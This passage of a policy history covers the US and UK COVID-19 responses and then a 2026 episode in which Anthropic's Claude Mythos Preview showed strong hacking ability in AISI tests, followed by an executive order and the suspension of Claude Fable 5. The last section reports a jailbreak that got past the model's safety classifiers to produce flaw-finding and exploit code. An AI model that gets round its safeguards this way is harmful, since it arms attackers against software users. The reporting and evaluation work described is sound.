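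Survey testing also needed less protection against error than hospital testing does. If a survey finds an unexpected case, a certified laboratory can repeat the test before anyone acts on it, as Washington State's did here. The danger that Shuren and Stenzel describe comes mostly from results that go straight to patients. American rules allowed research that returned no results to the people tested, but a researcher who finds a dangerous infection can hardly withhold the result. Days after the discovery, state regulators told the study to stop until its laboratory had a certificate. In May FDA halted a successor programme, backed by the local health authority and the Gates Foundation, until it had authorization.

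### Repairing the international alarm

The independent panel wanted WHO to be able to send investigators quickly to any new outbreak and publish what they found without delay. Governments agreed to less than this when they amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them.

The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general may declare one when an infectious disease already counts as an international emergency, is spreading or likely to spread widely within many countries, threatens to overwhelm their health systems and disrupt their economies, and needs a much stronger joint response. Each country must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and a new committee of governments oversees that work.

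The amendments would not have made the declaration of January 2020 come sooner. The committee had asked for a warning level below a full emergency, but the amendments added one above it. WHO still needs a government's consent to enter a country, and its recommendations are still not binding. Ministers may find it harder to delay once WHO has declared the higher level, but the regulations do not force them to act.

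WHO's member states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. It commits countries to prevent and prepare for outbreaks and to share vaccines, treatments and tests more fairly. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return for that material, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Governments aimed to settle the annex by the assembly of May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so it offers no protection against an outbreak in 2026.

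The United States is outside both. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and stop taking part in the negotiations. In July 2025 his administration rejected the amended regulations, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty. The withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026.

Shuren and Stenzel's first lesson of 2020 for their own government was the need for an international plan, ideally agreed in advance, to share patient samples as soon as a new threat appears. American laboratories had lost weeks because they didn't have these samples. The annex to the Pandemic Agreement is the main attempt to write such a plan, and the United States has given up its say in it.

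## Who led the American COVID-19 response: agencies, supplies and Operation Warp Speed

While laboratories waited for a working test, the White House kept changing who was in charge. Between 29 January and 19 March 2020, it moved the lead from the health secretary to the Vice President and then to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally deals with hurricanes and floods. In a pandemic exercise the previous summer, officials had found that they disagreed about who would lead.

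### Crimson Contagion

HHS ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states and 87 hospitals. HuffPost reported that in the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

Federal plans made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, but participants in a 2019 exercise disagreed about what that meant, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). Some thought HHS would direct the whole response. Others thought it would direct only the medical side while FEMA managed the effects on everything else. The participants followed the second interpretation. HHS and FEMA then both sent briefings to the White House, and nobody was sure which were official. States did not know which agency to ask for supplies. Presidential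 directives added to the confusion, because one from 2003 gave the lead to the homeland security secretary and another from 2016 allowed a different department to take it.

The exercise also showed that HHS had no means of assigning work to other departments and little money to pay them for it. FEMA can send other agencies work orders, known as mission assignments, and pay for them from its Disaster Relief Fund once the president declares an emergency or a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law. But participants doubted that the Stafford Act covered a pandemic, and HHS thought a nationwide declaration unlikely. Without one, HHS would have to ask Congress for money, which could take more than two months. HHS would need over $10 billion immediately to compete with other countries for vaccines and protective equipment.

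HHS completed its report in the winter of 2019–20. GAO's *Biodefense* reports that officials at HHS and FEMA said COVID-19 had arrived before they could act on the findings. That explains the lack of action in the months after the exercise, but not in the decade before it. GAO counted 74 federal interagency exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, at least 22 of which simulated a natural influenza outbreak. GAO had also warned in 2018 that a pandemic response could be "fragmented". Chris Currie, a GAO director, told Good Morning America that agencies often do not close the gaps they find, and that nobody tracks whether they have (*Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018*).

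Exercises also prepare people mainly for the events they rehearse. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported GAO's finding that HHS had never practised bringing Americans home from abroad during an epidemic. In late January 2020, several parts of HHS met evacuees from Wuhan at a California air base and disagreed about which part was in charge.

### From the health secretary to FEMA

Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *FEMA’s Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, trace each change of lead and its legal basis.

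| Date in 2020 | Who led | What the change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Health secretary Alex Azar, as chair of a new White House task force | Azar could call other departments together but could not give them orders |
| 31 January | Azar, after declaring a public health emergency | He led all federal public health and medical work and could use some emergency powers over grants and contracts |
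| 26 February | Vice President Mike Pence, with Azar still chairing the task force | Pence could settle disputes in the President's name, but had no legal power of his own over the agencies |
| 13 March | HHS, with FEMA in charge of disaster aid | FEMA could order other federal agencies to help the states and pay for it from the Disaster Relief Fund |
| 18–20 March | FEMA, with HHS leading on public health | FEMA could set priorities for the whole response, with little new legal power |

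Azar's two titles did not solve the problem the exercise had found. He led the medical response, but a pandemic also involves airports, prisons, schools and the armed forces, and he could only ask the departments responsible for those to help. Pence had more influence. FEMA's leaders later praised the task force under him for making quick decisions and removing obstacles. But disagreeing with Pence meant disagreeing with the President, so Pence's authority depended on the President's attention.

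FEMA was barely involved until March. It told Congress that it was not on the task force and declined to testify at a hearing about the response because it had little to say. On 4 March it was readying more than 50 teams to help states but said it was not preparing for a Stafford Act declaration.

The most important legal change came on 13 March, when President Trump declared a Stafford Act emergency for the whole country. No president had done this before, and he did it without waiting for governors to ask. The Act had not changed since August, when participants in Crimson Contagion doubted that it applied. A declaration in early February would probably have been just as lawful, and it would have given the government's disaster managers six more weeks. Congress moved faster than HHS had feared and approved about $8 billion within two weeks of the administration's first request.

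On 18 March Trump and Pence told FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, that his agency would now lead the whole federal response. They told governors by video the next day. The government's written COVID-19 plan, which named HHS as the lead, was less than a week old. In its review, FEMA (2021) reported that senior officials found the lines of authority clear but many staff did not. Some were still working from the 13 March announcement and had not heard that their agency was now in charge.

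FEMA and HHS then set up a joint group to decide how to share out scarce supplies. Its four members were Gaynor, two HHS assistant secretaries and a CDC scientist, and it met daily from 20 March to 2 June. HHS also moved eight task forces, on subjects such as testing and hospitals, into FEMA's operations centre. The task forces' members had rarely worked under FEMA's procedures, and some task forces duplicated existing FEMA teams. Staff did not always know which decisions needed the joint group's approval.

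Critics in Congress argued that the White House had brought FEMA in too late. California's emergency services director agreed that FEMA came in late but praised its response. The evidence supports him on both points. FEMA had regional offices, links with every state and a system for moving goods, none of which HHS could match. But changing the lead agency in the middle of an emergency took time, and FEMA had other work. It began returning the task forces to HHS in May and June, as the hurricane season approached, and 25 named Atlantic storms had formed by the end of September.

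None of these leaders could command the states. Governors decided when to close schools and businesses, and they bought much of their own equipment.

### Masks and ventilators

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies run by HHS, held about 12 million usable N95 masks at the start of 2020. HHS estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic. The stockpile had sent out about 85 million during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. Federal agencies did not place bulk orders for more until mid-March 2020.

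On 16 March Trump advised governors to try getting ventilators and other equipment themselves, but federal agencies were competing with them for supplies. At the video meeting on 19 March where Pence announced that FEMA was taking charge, Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts complained that his state had lost three large orders to federal buyers. Trump was still telling states to buy for themselves that day, and he told reporters that the federal government was "not a shipping clerk".

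Andrew Cuomo, New York's governor, compared the result to "being on eBay with 50 other states". He said that rival bids had driven the price of a ventilator from $25,000 to $45,000 and that FEMA then joined the bidding. In the short run this competition mostly raised prices, because factories could not quickly make more. Supplies also went to the states that could pay most or move fastest, whether or not they had the most patients. But state buying let governors act when federal buyers were slow. Massachusetts, for instance, flew in its own masks from China on a football team's plane.

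FEMA's task was difficult because it did not know what anyone needed. Most American hospitals are private, and they had no system for reporting their stocks to federal officials. FEMA, HHS and the Defense Department's supply agency kept records in separate systems that could not exchange data. According to Federal News Network, neither FEMA nor HHS understood the domestic supply chain at the start. The Homeland Security inspector general found in *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021) that FEMA had no process for allocating the limited supply of protective equipment.

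Requests for ventilators show what happened without that information. The stockpile had 16,600 ventilators ready to send out in March. Between 16 and 31 March, states, territories and tribal nations asked for 133,239, eight times as many. States feared running short, and those that expected rationing had reason to ask for more than they needed. From 1 April, FEMA made applicants show how many ventilators they had, how full their hospitals were and whether they could open new intensive care beds.

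The expected ventilator shortage did not come. On 12 May FEMA's data showed 106,069 ventilators nationwide, with only 29,192 in use, or 28 per cent. Doctors had learned to treat many patients without them, and the number of new patients had fallen. FEMA's new rule of refusing to send ventilators without evidence of need was sensible and required no extra legal power. HHS could have adopted it in February if it had expected the requests.

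#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gave the federal government powers that no state had. It lets the president require companies to put certain orders ahead of all others, control how scarce goods are distributed, and pay for new production capacity. A company with a federal "rated" order has to fill it first, even if another customer ordered earlier or pays more.

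On 18 March Trump gave the HHS secretary the power to prioritize medical orders. FEMA took over the response the next day, but its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, did not receive the same power over medical supplies until 27 March. So for more than a week, the lead agency was responsible for supplies while another agency held the strongest legal tool for getting them.

On 27 March Trump also told HHS to use the Act to make General Motors accept ventilator orders. On 8 April HHS signed a $489 million contract with the company for 30,000 ventilators, to be delivered by the end of August. By September the federal government had more than 138,000 ventilators available, most of which it had ordered for a peak that had already passed. In early April Trump also ordered FEMA to obtain N95 masks from 3M, and the company agreed to import 166.5 million over three months, mostly from its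 factories in China.

Critics thought Trump should have used the Defense Production Act weeks earlier, and their argument is persuasive for masks, because the shortage lasted for months. But a rated order gives a buyer priority without adding manufacturing capacity. The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) found that the country lacked the domestic capacity to make critical medical supplies quickly. FEMA also reported that it had too few trained staff for the complex work of using the Act. Earlier orders would have brought machines and workers into production sooner, which changing the lead agency earlier would not have done by itself.

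FEMA made better use of what companies already knew. Six commercial distributors that handled about 90 per cent of the country's medical supplies gave FEMA data on their stocks and deliveries. In return, FEMA paid to fly their goods from overseas factories, but required them to sell about half of each shipment in the worst-affected places.

### Operation Warp Speed

The government organized the search for a vaccine differently, as a joint programme of HHS and the Defense Department called Operation Warp Speed, which Trump announced on 15 May 2020. The programme aimed to produce 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. According to HSToday, developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years.

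The programme had two leaders. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, made the scientific decisions. General Gustave Perna, who had commanded the Army's supply organization, ran manufacturing and delivery. They reported to Azar and the defence secretary, Mark Esper. HHS supplied most of the money and the scientists who had funded earlier vaccine work, while the Army supplied hundreds of contracting officers used to buying complex products in large quantities. For most of the big manufacturing deals, Army officers signed the contracts and HHS paid.

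Several of these deals were "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many federal purchasing rules. They let officials negotiate quickly with companies that might otherwise avoid government work, but outsiders could learn less about prices and terms.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the programme spread its risk by supporting six vaccines, two of each of three types. Messenger RNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, viral-vector vaccines deliver instructions inside a different, weakened virus, and protein vaccines contain the viral piece itself.

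| Company | Type | Main federal awards in 2020 | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only after FDA allowed the vaccine's use | Authorized 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | $955 million for development and $1.5 billion for 100 million doses | Authorized 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $456 million for development and $1 billion for 100 million doses | Authorized 27 February 2021 |
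| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion for development and 300 million doses | Never authorized |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, including 100 million doses | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion, including 100 million doses | Never authorized |

These awards come to almost $11 billion. With later orders, treatments and distribution, most estimates put the programme's cost at about $18 billion.

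Companies normally develop a vaccine in sequence. They test it on animals, then on a few dozen people for safety, then on hundreds to find the right dose, and finally on many thousands to learn whether it prevents disease. They spend heavily on production only after good results, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed's managers overlapped some of these stages and paid companies to start large-scale production during the final trials. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away. This created a large financial risk without a correspondingly greater medical risk to volunteers and patients, because the companies still completed trials of about 30,000 people or more.

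Moderna and Pfizer began their final trials on 27 July and reported in November that their vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of cases. The first Americans outside the trials received a dose on 14 December.

Officials in the joint programme also used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers' orders for materials ahead of other customers', and Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production* reported that the Defense Department lent manufacturers its own quality-control staff when they could not hire enough. A health agency working alone would have struggled to do all this in a few months.

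FDA, however, remained outside the programme's command. Peter Marks, who ran FDA's vaccine centre and had helped devise Warp Speed, left the programme within weeks because he would have to judge the programme's products. In the autumn the White House objected to FDA's requirement that companies follow at least half their volunteers for two months after their last dose before applying for authorization, but FDA published it anyway. The requirement delayed the first applications until after the November election and gave doctors a reason to trust the vaccines.

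### What made Warp Speed fast

Much of the science was ready before Operation Warp Speed began. Researchers had studied the related SARS and MERS viruses for years and had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna and government scientists settled their vaccine design on 13 January, within days of China publishing the genome, and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March, two months before the programme began. With a virus that scientists understood less well, the same organization and budget might have produced no vaccine in 2020.

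Pfizer finished first without federal money for development. It ran its own trials, used its own factories and paid for its own early production, while the German government supported its partner, BioNTech. Warp Speed gave Pfizer a guaranteed buyer. Pfizer's success is good evidence that a company with enough capital did not need federal command to develop a vaccine. It is weaker evidence about Moderna, a small firm that had never brought a product to market and could not have afforded a 30,000-person trial and mass production at the same time. Even Pfizer ran short of materials, and in December it got government help obtaining them as part of an agreement to supply 100 million more doses.

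Money alone doesn't explain the speed either. Under Warp Speed, officials also paid Regeneron $450 million for an antibody treatment, and FDA authorized it in November. Yet hospitals left most of the early supply of antibody treatments unused that winter. Patients needed an infusion soon after infection, and many hospitals had neither the staff nor a separate space to give it. The vaccine and antibody efforts had the same leaders and generous funding, but their results differed once success depended on thousands of independent hospitals.

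The narrow goal therefore mattered a great deal. Slaoui and Perna had to turn money into vials of approved vaccine, which was hard, but their progress was easy to measure. They did not have to persuade people to wear masks, decide whether schools should open or make state governments agree. Their command largely ended when the vaccine reached the states. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. In mid-December Perna apologized to governors for promising more doses than he could send. He had counted some that had not yet passed quality checks.

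State health departments had warned that they needed about $8 billion to run the vaccination campaign. Before late December 2020 the federal government had given them $340 million for it, far less than it had spent on just one of the vaccines. On 28 January 2021 GAO reported that a comprehensive distribution plan was still "a work in progress" and that agencies had not acted on 27 of its 31 earlier recommendations about the pandemic.

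Unified command did not prevent a mistake like the one that had ruined CDC's test. The programme relied on one contractor's plant in Baltimore to make the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 workers there contaminated enough ingredient for about 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses with material from the AstraZeneca vaccine. Congressional investigators later estimated that nearly 400 million doses were destroyed because of problems at the plant. Americans still had plenty of vaccine because Pfizer and Moderna used other factories.

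The strongest evidence for Warp Speed's joint command comes from the summer and autumn of 2020, when officials had to sign contracts, build production lines and find materials at the same time. Two departments that might have waited for each other had common leaders, who could succeed because Congress had already provided the money and others had already done the basic research.

### After the emergency

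In January 2022 GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its "high risk" list, which names the federal operations most vulnerable to waste or failure or most in need of change. GAO had found the same problems for more than a decade, including unclear roles, incomplete data and poor communication. According to Healthcare IT News' *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'*, HHS had carried out 33 of GAO's 115 recommendations, and 72 were still outstanding. By April 2023 GAO had made 155 recommendations, and HHS had not carried out 91 of them.

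The listing carries no penalty, as the Associated Press (2022) noted, but it draws Congress's attention to problems. The number of open recommendations is an imperfect measure, since some matter much more than others and GAO was adding new ones faster than a busy department could act on them. But many of the old ones concerned roles and plans, which officials could have settled before 2020 without new money or laws.

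Congress never created a national commission on COVID-19 like the 9/11 Commission. Currie of GAO told Federal News Network that nobody had comprehensively reviewed the federal response. The Covid Crisis Group, 34 experts led by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission, had hoped to prepare for an official inquiry. In April 2023 the group published its own account, *Lessons from the Covid War*, based on interviews with nearly 300 people.

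The group concluded that the country had excellent science but could not organize itself to use it. The CDC was built to study disease and give advice, and thousands of state and local health departments had to turn that advice into action with few staff and little federal direction. Without practical tools such as quick tests and clear plans for protecting nursing homes, officials fell back on closures, which the public then fought over. The group treated Warp Speed as an exception because people with industrial and purchasing experience ran it. Its account is persuasive on the test and on supplies. But the group had no power to demand documents and relied on people who agreed to talk, so it could not settle disputes about who had blocked what inside the White House.

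Congress made the main institutional change in December 2022, when it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. Its director would advise the president and coordinate the agencies, but could not command them. The White House had lost a similar team in 2018, when the National Security Council merged its global health unit into another office. Establishing the new office by law was supposed to prevent that from happening again.

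The White House's pandemic preparedness office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, and had 15 employees in 2024, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). By the summer of 2025 everyone had left. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that no senior White House official was then responsible for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefence. In July 2026 Sara Brenner, an FDA official, became the office's director. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* counted her as the only employee, while SEJ put the staff at two. Rachel Idowu, a new director of biological response at the National Security Council, works with her. The appointments came during a severe Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

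The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested government records on the office's planning that month. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to rebuild the White House's capacity and update the national biodefence strategies. A small office can still be useful if the president listens to its director and the agencies have good plans. But two people cannot keep every agency's plans up to date or run regular exercises, and they would have to recruit a team in the middle of an emergency. The law required the office to exist but left the president to choose its director and build up its staff.

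### Whether a more centralized state did better

In the United Kingdom, ministers in London ran England's health service directly and, unlike the US federal government, did not need the consent of fifty governors, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland controlled their own health policy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, can compel evidence, which the Covid Crisis Group could not do.

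The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the UK had entered the pandemic ill prepared. Officials had planned for influenza and paid too little attention to other diseases. Like the Americans, they had held an exercise, Cygnus, which showed in 2016 that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020 they had fully acted on only 8 of its 22 lessons, partly because they had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union. The inquiry criticized the rule that one department leads on each kind of emergency. It judged that the health department could not direct a crisis that reached into every part of government, and recommended that the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, take over in such cases. American officials had learned in August 2019 that HHS had the same limitation.

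The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, called the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". It described February 2020 as a lost month and the culture around the prime minister, Boris Johnson, as toxic and chaotic. It estimated that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by July if ministers had imposed the first lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March. That modelled figure depends on how people would have behaved in the extra week, but the inquiry's criticism of the delay does not depend on the exact number. The inquiry also thought that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Johnson had the authority to act in England but hesitated, and no governor or other body there could have acted before him. In the United States, California's governor ordered residents to stay at home on 19 March without waiting for a national decision.

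Central purchasing did not guarantee good purchasing either. The British government bought protective equipment for the whole health service in England, so hospitals there competed less than American states did. It spent about £12 billion in the first year and later wrote off almost £9 billion of that, because it had paid peak prices or bought equipment it could not use.

The World Health Organization estimated that in 2020 and 2021 there were about 109 excess deaths a year per 100,000 people in the UK, compared with 140 in the United States. The two populations differ in age, health and willingness to be vaccinated, so Britain's lower rate is weak evidence for central control.

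Central organization helped the UK most in vaccinating people. A small purchasing team, set up in April 2020, had ordered several types of vaccine early, as Warp Speed did. The health service already had almost everyone's records and could invite people in order of age and risk. By mid-February 2021 more than a fifth of the UK's population had received a first dose, compared with about an eighth of Americans. Part of that lead came from delaying second doses by up to 12 weeks so that more people could get a first, a risk that American regulators declined to take.

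## A sudden gain in AI capability: Claude Mythos Preview and the US response, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Officials therefore had to respond to a company's claims and some test results rather than to an attack. By the end of June the US government had warned the largest banks, ordered a voluntary system for reviewing such models, and caused Anthropic to take a newer model offline for 18 days.

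### What the tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, has measured models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

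The harder test, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment.

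In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could account for the rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Anthropic's model. The success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, is better evidence that the later version was more capable.

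The May results made an official response harder to plan. Anthropic had improved the model without renaming it, so a government that had tested it once in April would have been relying on old information. Within weeks, a second company had a model that matched Mythos Preview's April score, so restricting Anthropic alone could gain only a little time.

AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may also understate the danger, because AISI capped how much text the model could process in each attempt and the model's performance was still improving at the cap.

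AISI also estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long human experts would take. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI could not say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. A trigger tied to these tasks could not have detected further gains.

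### Who knew, and who had the model

Anthropic chose more than 40 companies and organizations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, to receive Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. The recipients were to find and repair flaws in important software before other companies produced similar models.

The Treasury had some warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about security shortly before the release, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Fed chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of large American banks at the Treasury, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's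 New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which already had the model, could not attend.

Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risk from Mythos Preview and similar models and were protecting their systems. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers were already in Washington that day. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders on 10 April, and the Telegraph reported that the Bank of England would do the same with banks and insurers.

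This was the fastest handoff of the spring, and it required no new legal authority. Financial authorities have dealt with the large banks for years and know whom to call. But they have authority over the possible victims of an attack, not over the company that made the model. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". He did not say when that would be or how officials would decide they had done so.

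The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Two weeks after the announcement, it still had no access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although Anthropic told Axios that it had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, but Axios could not establish whether this explained the delay.

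The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier AI under voluntary agreements with developers, was reportedly testing the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, was also using it, according to two people quoted in an earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026). The NSA's use was odd because the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute then before the courts. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

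Other agencies asked the White House budget office whether they were allowed to use the model. The office replied that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). So in April an agency's access depended on its relations with Anthropic and the state of a lawsuit. CISA, which would have had to advise a hospital under attack, had only a briefing to rely on.

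### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The White House planned to respond with an executive order (a presidential instruction to federal agencies) and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying in. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned President Trump that morning. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks passed on fears in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down.

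Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. A leaked draft had asked developers for access 90 days before release, but the final text asks for at most 30 days, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the system voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

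*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, states its policy in section 1 and then assigns these tasks.

| Section | Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and (b) | Put the defence of classified and military computer systems first | A committee on national security systems, and the defence secretary | 2 July |
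| 2(c) | Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools | CISA | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, a White House official | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | The White House budget office | 2 July |
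| 2(f) | Widen the hiring of security specialists | The federal personnel office | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Develop a classified test of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, the NSA and CISA together; the NSA's director decides which models qualify | 1 August |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary system for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA together | 1 August |
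| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | The Attorney General | No date |

The clearinghouse exists because models like Mythos Preview can find large numbers of flaws, which then have to be repaired. It would coordinate the search for flaws so that companies and agencies don't interfere with one another. It would also check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw no clear reason for the Treasury to run it instead of a technical agency, except perhaps Bessent's prominence in AI policy since April.

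To arrange early access, a developer could first ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides could choose together. The public release could come later still.

All of this depends on the developer's consent. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. A company may decline to submit a model, or submit it and release it even if officials find something alarming. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory system without relying on a statute. Under Section 5, the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

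Six models had come out in a recent three-month period, and supporters of a voluntary approach argued that a slow review could create a backlog and give companies a reason to release abroad or not take part. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the weaknesses of a voluntary approach: major developers may not take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days may be too short to find the danger. A store of sensitive details about models and software flaws would also attract attackers.

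Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models qualify. But three bodies must build the test and the access system together, and the order gives none of them the authority to settle disagreements. Although CAISI already had agreements with developers and experience testing their models, it has no task of its own, and its parent agency is only consulted. OpenAI and others argued publicly that evaluations belong in a civilian agency rather than an intelligence service.

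It is hard to tell how far the agencies have carried out the order. On 9 July, a week after the first deadlines, the Congressional Research Service listed every task without reporting that any was complete. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the coming budget year. Anthropic promised on 30 June to take part in the clearinghouse, but that does not show that it was working. On 23 July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country still had no trusted, standard way to evaluate frontier models. These accounts all predate the 1 August deadline for the test and the access system.

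### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting round such safeguards.

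Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the finding reached the government, apparently through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon would say only that governments often consult it about security risks.

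Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

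The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks claimed that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave full access to the stronger model's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had produced only routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

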